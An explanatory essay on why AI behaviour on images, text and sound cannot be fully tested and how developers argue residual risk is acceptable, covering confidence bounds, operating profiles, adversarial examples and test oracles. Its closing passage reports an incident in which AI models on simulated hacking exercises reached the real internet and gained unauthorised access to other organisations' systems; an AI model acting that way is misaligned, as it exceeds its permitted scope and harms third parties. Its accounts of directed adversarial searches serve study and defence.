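# Why AI behaviour on images, text and sound cannot be fully predicted, and how a developer can show that the remaining risk is acceptable

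## What a claim of acceptable residual risk says

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after its makers have taken measures to reduce it. Engineers have long used the idea in aviation, rail and medicine. It also applies to AI systems that take in images, text or sound, because these systems can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, and their developers can rarely promise correct behaviour on every one. A developer can instead argue that the remaining failures are rare enough and mild enough for a particular use.

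### Inputs as numbers, models as fitted functions

A digital camera records a picture as a grid of pixels and stores three numbers for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. One frame of high-definition video, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, therefore contains 6,220,800 numbers. To record sound, a microphone and its electronics measure the air pressure thousands of times a second. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, ten seconds of sound produce 160,000 numbers. For text, a program splits the words into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The input dimension is the number of separate values in one input.

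A model is a mathematical function that turns such a list into another list. An obstacle detector might return a number for each pixel, giving how likely it is to be part of an obstacle. A text model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same query can produce different answers.

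Developers choose a general form for this function, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An algorithm then changes the parameters step by step to reduce the model's errors on a collection of examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee for the National Academies, describes this procedure and warns that even a model with no errors on its training examples may err on new images after deployment. The mathematical guarantees that exist for new images rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

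In conventional engineering, each component has a written specification. The National Academies explain that a learned component has a set of training examples instead, which is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, draws the same contrast between functions that follow a specification and functions that follow data. Ordinary programs also have plenty of bugs, but a reviewer can check the code against its specification and look for the line that is wrong, which isn't possible with a list of a billion parameters.

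People also seldom use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Claims about risk concern the whole system, since a filter in it may stop a model's bad answer before anyone reads it.

### Two invented systems and some vocabulary

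System A is a driverless train with a forward-facing camera and a model that detects obstacles on the track. The train brakes when the model reports an obstacle. It meets an obstacle once every ten hours of running. System B is a text assistant that answers 1,000,000 queries a day. Both systems and all their numbers are invented for illustration.

Real systems resemble System A. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) worked through the case of a driverless regional train whose camera model sorts pixels into track and everything else. They say nobody can guarantee that a system with learned parameters will behave as intended in every situation it meets, because developers do not set the parameters directly and the models are often too complex for people to follow how they reach an output.

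The basic terms come from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A malfunction, or failure, is an output that breaks a stated requirement and can lead to harm in the use considered. System A malfunctions when it overlooks a person on the track; system B malfunctions when, for example, it gives someone a dangerous dose for a medicine. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in cars, uses a separate term, functional insufficiency, when the equipment works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. "Malfunction", in the broad sense used here, includes those cases.

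The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. For system A, this might be one regional line, by day, in any weather except thick fog. The operating profile also describes how often different inputs occur. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) follows older work on software in defining the profile as a probability distribution over the inputs that occur in actual operation. Two railways can have the same operating domain but different profiles if deer are common on one and rare on the other.

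A demand is one occasion on which the system must respond correctly. For system B, that is one query. For system A, it is one obstacle, even though the camera may take hundreds of video frames as the train approaches. If both systems fail on one demand in 10,000, system A misses an obstacle about once in 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years of continuous running, while system B fails 100 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures in the same way, by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. A failure percentage therefore means little without the expected number of demands.

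A failure rate also means little without the severity of the failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. A detector that stops the train for every plastic bag is unreliable and will annoy passengers, but it may never hurt anyone. An assistant that almost never errs may still be unacceptable if its one bad answer in a month kills somebody.

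### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the developer of system B puts 10,000 queries to it, reviewers check every answer, and they find no failure. Someone could then make any of four claims, each stronger than the one above it:

1. No failure occurred in the tests.
2. On inputs like the tests, the failure rate is below a stated bound.
3. In use, the failure rate is below a stated bound.
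4. Failure is impossible.

People move down this list without noticing. The test team writes "no failures in 10,000 tests". Someone summarising the result for managers writes "failure rate: 0%", and whoever writes the product page puts "never gives dangerous advice". Each rewording needs support that the 10,000 answers do not provide, although each writer probably feels that they have only shortened the sentence.

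Even the bare test record covers only 10,000 particular answers, and it is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement of them. It does not show how the system will handle the same queries next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports experiments in which language models received identical prompts repeatedly under fixed settings. Failures occurred at a rate of about 5.5 percent even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few repeats and settled at a higher level only after more repeats.

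If system B's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, it would still pass 10,000 independent tests without a failure about 37 times in 100. At a true rate of 3 in 10,000, it would do so about 5 times in 100. Passing all 10,000 tests therefore supports only the claim, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. This limit is called a confidence bound, and the method that produces it is wrong only in a stated share of cases. For system B, the bound would still allow about 300 failures a day. More tests without a failure lower the bound but never bring it to zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations of language models on mathematics problems with a sample size of one million. Where a model had no failures, the upper limit was still 0.00053 percent, or about five in a million.

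That bound holds for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. To carry it over to real use, the developer has to show that the tests match the operating profile, or correct for the mismatch. Write P(x) for how often the input x occurs in use and f(x) for the chance that the system fails on it. The failure rate per demand is the sum over all inputs:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

The developer's model and safeguards determine f, but the users supply P. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people using the same program can face different failure rates. Suppose system B fails on 1 in 100 questions about medicine doses and on 1 in 100,000 other queries. In a school where one query in 1,000 concerns doses, it fails about once in 50,000 queries. In a pharmacy where one query in five concerns doses, the same system fails about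 once in 500 queries, a rate about 100 times higher.

Because faults matter in proportion to how often use triggers them, a count of faults is also a poor guide. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble on average once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. Testers are right to choose difficult and suspicious cases when looking for faults, but to support a claim about use they have to follow the profile or reweight their results to fit it. If system B's 10,000 queries came from a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, they probably don't follow any particular profile of use.

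The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Developers also cannot check some of the assumptions in advance. The National Academies give the example of a component that raises an alarm at unfamiliar objects. Engineers can measure its error rate on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but the result carries over only if those objects are representative of the ones it will encounter later.

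Testing cannot establish that a failure is impossible, because the system could still fail on an untested input. Only a proof that covers every possible input can establish this, and developers can obtain such proofs for some narrow properties. To prove that "system A never overlooks a person", they would first have to define, in terms of pixel values, what counts as a person in the picture. Nobody has a satisfactory definition, and the National Academies raise the same problem for cars.

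To claim that residual risk is acceptable, a developer combines the bound for use with the severity of the failures and compares the result with an acceptance criterion, which is the stated maximum residual risk at which people may use the system. The claim is much stronger than a clean test record, but it falls far short of a promise that nothing will go wrong.

### Why the standard is acceptable risk and not zero risk

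ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on society's current values. It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The guide states that all products include hazards and so keep some residual risk. It therefore calls it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, as the word suggests in everyday speech.

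Commercial flying is an example of success under this definition. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for jet aircraft of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, but the risk is still not zero. A rule that demanded zero risk would ground every aircraft and keep system A in its depot. It could also do harm, because measures against one risk can raise another. A detector so sensitive that it never misses anything would trigger hard braking for shadows, which throws standing passengers to the floor.

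How much risk is acceptable depends on the use. The National Academies note that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline passenger would today. The risk a trained model poses also depends on its use. An assistant that occasionally invents details is more dangerous in a clinic than when the same model drafts party invitations, because the likely harm and the mix of queries are different. Risk also depends on the chances that other people can intervene. System A's detector carries less risk on a slow train with an attendant at the front than on a fast train with nobody aboard to brake.

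A company that wants to sell a product has a reason to call its risk "acceptable", so the claim is open to doubt if the company alone decides. The National Academies say that setting the level requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The law is moving in that direction. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category of system.

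### The order of the work

No standard gives developers a set procedure to follow. ISO states that AI applications in vehicles are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed general requirements to lead to an acceptably low residual risk. Each project therefore needs its own argument, although the work has a natural order.

The developer first sets a target for the stated use, in numbers where possible, and does so before testing so that the results cannot influence it. Because each kind of evidence has gaps, the developer then combines several: representative tests, estimates of failures too rare to appear in those tests, deliberate searches for failures, and proofs for the parts of the problem that allow them.

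For demanding uses, the model's own record will usually not be enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent, which counts as excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that existing methods achieve for critical subsystems. They consider this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The developer therefore adds safeguards around the model, such as a second sensor on system A or a filter on system B's answers, and assesses the model and safeguards together.

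The developer then combines the target, the evidence and the safeguards into a safety case, a structured argument that other people can examine and challenge. Someone has to keep that argument valid for as long as the system runs. Old test results may no longer describe the system in service once a new version of the model changes how often it fails on each input, or a new group of users changes which inputs occur.

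## Why the inputs cannot all be tested, and why random tests miss nearby errors

A developer cannot test every possible image, sound or text, and so needs an argument about the untested ones. The large number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty.

### Counting the inputs

Many image models work on pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high. With three colour values per pixel, such a picture consists of 150,528 values. Each value can take 256 levels, so there are 256^150,528, or about 10^362,507, different pictures. One second of sound, with 16,000 measurements and 65,536 possible levels for each (16 bits), allows about 10^77,064 recordings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

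Nearly all of these pictures look like television static, and nearly all of the texts are gibberish. Leaving those out doesn't help much, because even if only one picture in 10^300,000 looked like a photograph, there would still be 10^62,507 photographs. A single photograph also has at least 10^45,313 near-copies in which each colour value either stays the same or changes by one level. No person could tell these copies apart, but each is a different list of numbers and could in principle lead to a different output. System A's high-definition frames are larger and allow about 10^14,981,179 pictures.

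### Why ordinary software is easier to test

An ordinary program can accept just as many inputs. For example, a program that inverts a picture's colours by replacing each value v with 255 − v accepts the same 10^362,507 pictures as the image model. But a reviewer can read the line that does the subtraction, see that it applies to every value in every picture, and test all 256 values. After that, there is little point in testing more pictures.

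An equivalence class is a group of inputs that a program handles in the same way. As *TopoMap* (2025) describes the method, testers divide the inputs into these classes and test a few representatives of each, assuming that the others would behave alike. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) calls this assumption the uniformity hypothesis and reports that testing by input ranges has repeatedly worked well for the software built into vehicles and machines.

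In ordinary software, testers can justify the assumption by looking at the code. Suppose a train's control program contains the instruction "above 40 km/h, brake". The same instruction handles 60 km/h and 75 km/h, so a tester who has seen the brakes work at 60 can be fairly confident about 75 and will spend the remaining time on 40 and 41. This can work even for old, undocumented programs. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) presents a method that infers the classes from the compiled code.

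A trained model also runs as code, but its code doesn't sort inputs in this way. Every picture goes through the same multiplications and additions, and only the numbers differ. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that almost any single image executes 100 percent of the code. Executing every line is therefore much weaker evidence for a neural network than for an ordinary program. The white paper also describes equivalence classes as extremely difficult to define when the input is a set of pixels.

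Testers can still group inputs by content. For system A, one group might be "adult in an orange vest, standing on the track, in daylight", and for system B, "questions about the dose of a common painkiller". These groups make sense to people, but nothing in the model guarantees that it handles all members of a group alike. The assistant could answer correctly for an adult and wrongly for "my son, who weighs 20 kilos". Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, therefore speak of "believed equivalence". An expert uses judgement to define the groups, and each group stands only as long as all its test cases give consistent results. When a new case breaks the pattern, the testers split the group in two. This is a sensible way to organise test cases, but a group that has not yet been split may still contain an untested case that would split it.

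*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, goes further and proposes basing the classes on the trained network itself. It notes that until recently, people assumed such classes could not be calculated for image networks, even approximately. To estimate the remaining error probability, it suggests statistical tests based on the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to own every picture card in a series. With 1,000 equally common classes, it takes about 7,500 random images on average to meet each class at least once. A class that turns up once in a million images takes about a million images to meet, so rare kinds of obstacle still require very large tests even if the classes are right.

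### Distance in many dimensions

Without classes, a tester could rely on a large random sample if each input had only two or three values. The sample should leave no big gaps, and a model that is right on one input is presumably right on inputs that differ only slightly. This approach fails when each input has thousands of values, as a picture does, because of an effect that mathematicians call concentration of measure.

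Coin tosses are a simple example of the effect. Getting three or seven heads in ten tosses is not unusual, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads is almost always between 48 and 52 percent. A quantity that depends only a little on each of many independent values hardly varies.

The same thing happens to points on a sphere. A point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a random point, each square is about 1/n on average, so each number is typically about 1/√n in size, which is about 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Whichever direction is chosen as the north pole, a random point's height above or below the equator is also typically about 1/√n, so nearly the whole surface lies in a narrow band around the equator.

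Suppose a model's error region, the set of inputs on which it fails, is a cap around the pole covering 1 percent of the sphere's surface. On an ordinary globe, the cap begins at a height of 0.98, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, it begins at a height of about 0.10, because so little of the surface lies higher. Only one random point in 100 lands in the cap, but most of the others are only a short step away from it.

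### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this with real networks on an artificial task. Random points lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. The task is still instructive, even though the networks are old, because the right answer is known for every input.

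The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new random points from each of the two spheres. It made no errors in these 20 million tests, which implies with 95 percent confidence that its error rate on such points is below about 1.5 in ten million.

Next they searched for errors with a program that started at a random point and took small steps in the direction that most increased the network's training error. After each step, the program moved the point back onto its own sphere, so every point along the way was a valid input with the same correct answer. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair lay 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a sample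 of that size. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model fails on it.

The effect depended on the number of dimensions. When the researchers repeated the training with 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors, although this doesn't prove that none exist.

A simpler network in the same study makes it possible to see how a model can be almost always right and still be wrong nearby. This network places a point on the inner sphere if

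α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are numbers that the network has learned. It classifies every point correctly only if each α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10^−20. Yet 325 of the 500 α's were outside the permitted range. A random point spreads its length fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum comes out close to the average of all the α's, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. A point that puts most of its length on a few bad coordinates gets the wrong answer, but random sampling practically never produces such a point.

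Their theorem turns the geometry into a limit that holds for any model on this task. If μ is the share of the inner sphere on which the model fails, and d is the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, then, up to a constant factor,

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all error regions of a given size, a cap lies farthest from the other points on average. For an error rate of 1 percent in 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

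The researchers compared this limit with 60 trained networks, from the simple one above to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. In nearly all cases, the errors were about as far away as the theorem permits. On this task, errors were nearby because even a few errors in 500 dimensions lie close to almost every point, not because the networks had unusually bad boundaries. The only way to avoid nearby errors is to have no errors at all, which the simple network achieved when it trained on an unlimited supply of points.

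### Random changes and chosen changes in real images

Photographs don't lie on spheres, so the result might not apply to them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, ran a comparable test on standard collections of images. For three collections, they trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used two existing networks that choose among 1,000 categories.

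For each image the network classified correctly, they calculated the direction in which a change would raise the network's error fastest and looked for the smallest change in that direction that made the network fail. Then they applied 2,000 random changes to the same image, at up to 2, 5 or 10 times the size of that smallest change, and recorded whether any of them made the network fail. Size means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values.

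| Images (values per image) | Correct when unchanged | Fail under a chosen change | Fail under any of 2,000 random changes, up to 5 times larger | The same, up to 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (3,072) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing (784) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs (2,700) | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
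| ImageNet, ResNet50 network (150,528) | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network (150,528) | 66.5% | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

The figures are for test images, and the last two columns count only images that had failed under a chosen change. Random changes up to twice as large caused failures in fewer than 0.4 percent of these images in all three of the smaller collections. On ImageNet, where each image has far more values, even random changes up to ten times as large rarely caused failures. The ImageNet networks also differ from the others in design and task, so comparisons between rows are suggestive at best, but the contrast between chosen and random changes is clear within each row.

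A short calculation shows why random changes are so ineffective. Suppose the nearest part of the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance ε from the image. A tester draws random changes evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball, with radius √(δ² − ε²), centred on the nearest point of the boundary. In n dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the n-th power of its radius, so the chance of landing beyond the boundary is at most

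½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If random changes can be up to five times as large as the distance to the boundary, the smaller ball's radius is only 2 percent shorter than the large one's. In three dimensions, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary can be as high as 47 percent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor of 0.98 applies 3,072 times and the chance drops to about 3 in 10^28. The chance drops because a random change spreads its length over thousands of directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary.

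The formula underestimates how often random changes cause errors. With a chance of 3 in 10^28, no image should have failed under 2,000 random changes, but 2.6 percent of the images did. Real boundaries probably curve or approach an image from several sides. The researchers also searched in only one direction per image, so the true distance to the boundary may be shorter than the one they found. Even so, random changes generally miss errors that a directed search finds easily.

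Sutton and colleagues also show that a moderate safety margin helps to hide these errors from random tests. In one of their mathematical models, a gap separates two classes of points. As the dimension grows, the chance that a random change causes an error falls towards zero. Without the gap, random changes cause errors at a steady rate however many dimensions there are. A developer would notice a classifier without a gap at once, because the slightest noise would cause errors. Well-behaved models have some margin around their ordinary inputs, which is enough to make random testing nearly useless for finding the errors just beyond it. Adding noise during training on CIFAR-10 barely reduced the share of images with nearby errors, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

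Suppose the developer of system A adds random sensor noise to 10,000 track pictures and sees no new failures. This is useful evidence that sensor noise is harmless, but it gives almost no information about the smallest change to a picture that would cause an error. It also can't replace tests with rain or low sun, which change many pixels together in a pattern.

### Are nearby errors inevitable?

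If almost every input is a short step from an error, perhaps no training method can prevent this. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem of this kind for a much wider class of problems than the spheres. Every colour value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so each picture is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A model divides the cube into regions, one for each label, and at most one region can fill more than half of the cube. For any other label, the points outside its region fill at least half of the cube, and concentration of measure implies that nearly every point in the cube is close to one of them. So if the pictures of such a class are spread widely enough through the cube, most of them must be close to a point with a different label.

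The theorem concerns a random picture from such a class. The probability that the model either gets it wrong or has an adversarial example within distance ε of it is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrected a slip in the original statement. U measures how dense the class is at its densest point, relative to an even spread of pictures over the whole cube. With an even spread, U is 1, and the formula guarantees that at least 99 percent of pictures have an error within distance 1. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 is a typical change of less than one level out of 256 per colour value, which nobody would see.

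The guarantee depends on U, which is large for real pictures because they are far from evenly spread. Even if the only restriction were that each of the 150,528 values could use just 99 percent of its range, U would rise to about 10^657. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 22, a typical change of 14 levels per value. Photographs are far more restricted than this, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

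Shafahi and colleagues discuss this way out and others. For instance, a model that may answer "don't know" need not label the whole cube, although an attacker could then push pictures into the "don't know" region. They also doubt that a high input dimension is the cause of the vulnerability. Replacing each pixel in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with a block of four identical ones quadruples the dimension but adds no information. They prove that the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the picture, stays the same. Models with ordinary training nevertheless did worse on the enlarged digits, which must be a weakness of the training. CIFAR-10 photographs have almost the same dimension as the enlarged digits (3,072 values against 3,136), yet they were far more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to the photographs' greater complexity. They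 consider the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how a change is measured.

Gilmer and colleagues had found something similar when they moved from spheres to the MNIST digits. They constructed an imaginary error region that covers 1 percent of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be much farther away than the network's were.

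*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust model can exist only if at least one class is strongly localised, meaning that nearly all of its pictures fit into a part of the cube of possible pictures whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This condition is not sufficient, since two tiny classes could still lie side by side. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust model does exist, because its boundary can run through the space between them.

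Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then checked whether classes of real images are localised in this way. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator. They shrank the images to several resolutions to change the dimension, n, but not the subject. They then fitted a box around each class and expressed its volume as e^(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The classes are therefore tiny, and as the dimension grows they shrink faster than the exponential rate that the condition requires.

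With a λ of 2.91, the inevitability theorem would apply only to changes of about 96 percent of the full range in every value, which would destroy the picture, so the theorem tells us nothing useful about these images. The volumes are rough estimates. Fitting a box takes at least as many images as dimensions, so the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered 300 original pictures per class to make 30,000. A real class surely contains more variety. Still, the margin is so wide that the theorem would remain uninformative for these images even if λ were considerably wrong.

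The networks became less robust as image resolution increased. The researchers trained 192 networks, with and without defences, using four designs and four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and attacked them all. For the most robust network at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to make 90 percent of the attacks succeed. From the lowest resolution to the highest, it fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated pictures. For seeds, the typical change needed fell from 6.6 levels per value to 1.7.

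"Easier" here means a smaller change per value. The total Euclidean length of the change rose, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds, because there were 39 times as many values to change. The change per value is the better guide to whether a person would notice. It also stays constant in the argument about enlarged digits, so the number of pixels alone does not explain why it fell.

### What remains unexplained

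Robust models seem possible for real images, but training doesn't produce them, and the reason is unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real data, or the design of neural networks.

Some evidence suggests that the networks themselves are a cause of these errors. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small calculation at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that such networks with random parameters, before any training, already have inputs close together that give outputs of opposite sign. Bad training data cannot be the cause in an untrained network. But the theorem guarantees a short distance only when the input has many values at each position, and an ordinary colour picture has three. The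 theorem also does not show that the weakness remains after training.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes an explanation for nearby errors that involves both the data and the network. It compares the images that people recognise as, for example, a cat with all the images that a network confidently labels "cat". The network's set has vastly more dimensions, so there are far more independent ways to alter an image without leaving the set. The paper reports this for several kinds of network and argues that robustness will require sets with as few dimensions as the human ones. This fits well with the tiny volumes of real image classes. A network has to label every point in the cube, including the vast majority that resemble no photograph, and its training examples hardly constrain those labels. A region with the wrong label can therefore extend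 very close to a real picture. So far, a theoretical argument connects the excess dimensions to nearby errors only in a simplified model.

All of this work concerns inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Sound can, but the smallest possible change to a text query is to add, remove or replace a token. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for changes to a limited number of pixels, which is closer to swapping words. That version still assumes that inputs are widely spread, which may not hold for text because meaningful sentences are a minute fraction of all token sequences. The theory therefore doesn't show whether changing one word of a harmless query could make system B give a harmful answer.

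For system A, no theorem gives the distance from a particular camera picture to the nearest error. Its developer has to look for errors with a directed search, or prove that there are none in a small region around the picture.

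## Why good test results may not carry over to use

Suppose the developer of system B stops looking for nearby errors and relies on one large test, in which 10,000 queries produce no failures. The failure rate is then probably below 3 in 10,000. That limit holds in use only if the reviewers judged the answers correctly, real users ask much the same things as the testers, and the model responds to both groups in the same way. Each of these assumptions can be wrong, and a larger test often would not correct the error.

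### No complete definition of a correct answer

A tester needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, called a test oracle. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle can be a pocket calculator. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that learned systems often have no single expected output for each input.

An annotator marks the people in system A's test pictures and must decide whether to count a worker half hidden by a signal box, a child on the platform with one foot over the edge, and a face on an advertising poster. These decisions define what counts as a person in the test. If the annotator leaves out everyone on the platform, a detector that misses the child can still get a perfect score.

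For text, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a written specification settles such questions. The specification was OpenAI's detailed public document on how its models should behave. The researchers generated more than 410,000 queries that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Three AI models each received the whole specification, a query and an answer from one of five OpenAI models, and judged whether the answer complied.

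Any two judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. They would have agreed nearly half the time by chance, so the usual measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The result therefore depended heavily on the voting rule. Among the queries on which the five models' answers differed most, all five answers were faulty in 9.7 percent of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4 percent when a single judge's objection was enough. The researchers had picked these queries for their difficulty, and human judges might agree more often, but testing more queries would not close the gap between the two figures.

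If reviewers disagree about whether 50 of system B's 10,000 test answers are failures, the failure rate in the test could be anywhere from zero to 0.5 percent. The higher rate would mean 5,000 failures a day in use. Testing a million answers would not narrow the range, because reviewers would disagree about roughly 5,000 of them.

The remedy depends on why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes disputes over whether an answer is safe to labelling mistakes, ambiguous rules and differing values. A second reviewer can catch mistakes. To reduce ambiguity, the developer can write down a ruling on each disputed case and check whether new reviewers agree on fresh examples. Neither step settles a difference in values, for instance over frank information about sex, so the developer has to choose a position and state it. Reports of injuries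 from actual use also help, because a patient's poisoning counts as harm however the rules are worded.

### Many rare situations

A system can meet unusual situations quite often even if each kind is so rare that no test plan includes it. Suppose 1 percent of system A's obstacles belong to 10,000 rare kinds, such as a sofa, a runaway horse or a person in a carnival costume, and each kind accounts for one obstacle in a million. If the detector always misses half of these kinds and nothing else, it misses 0.5 percent of all obstacles.

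Suppose an obstacle detector misses 5,000 equally rare kinds of obstacle, which together make up 0.5 percent of the obstacles it meets. In a random test of 10,000 obstacles, it misses about 50, nearly all of different kinds. The developer retrains it until it recognises all 50, then repeats the same test and finds no failures. The failure rate now appears to be below 0.03 percent. But the detector still misses about 4,950 kinds, so the rate has only fallen to 0.495 percent, more than 16 times that limit. A new random test of the same size would have produced about 50 failures.

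A developer can try to exclude rare conditions from the operating domain, but then a person or system has to recognise those conditions when they occur. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the car's perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the function can switch on when the driver still needs to steer, even though no component is broken. System A is allowed to run in any weather except thick fog, so its safety also depends on the person or system that decides whether fog is thick.

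Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes failures under a condition that nobody had planned. The company's Claude models were doing hacking exercises, with instructions that described a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, and in four incidents they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because the search included many sessions unrelated to cybersecurity. Ordinary tests would not have measured how often the models would do this under the same misconfiguration, because the test designers didn't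 expect the connection to exist.

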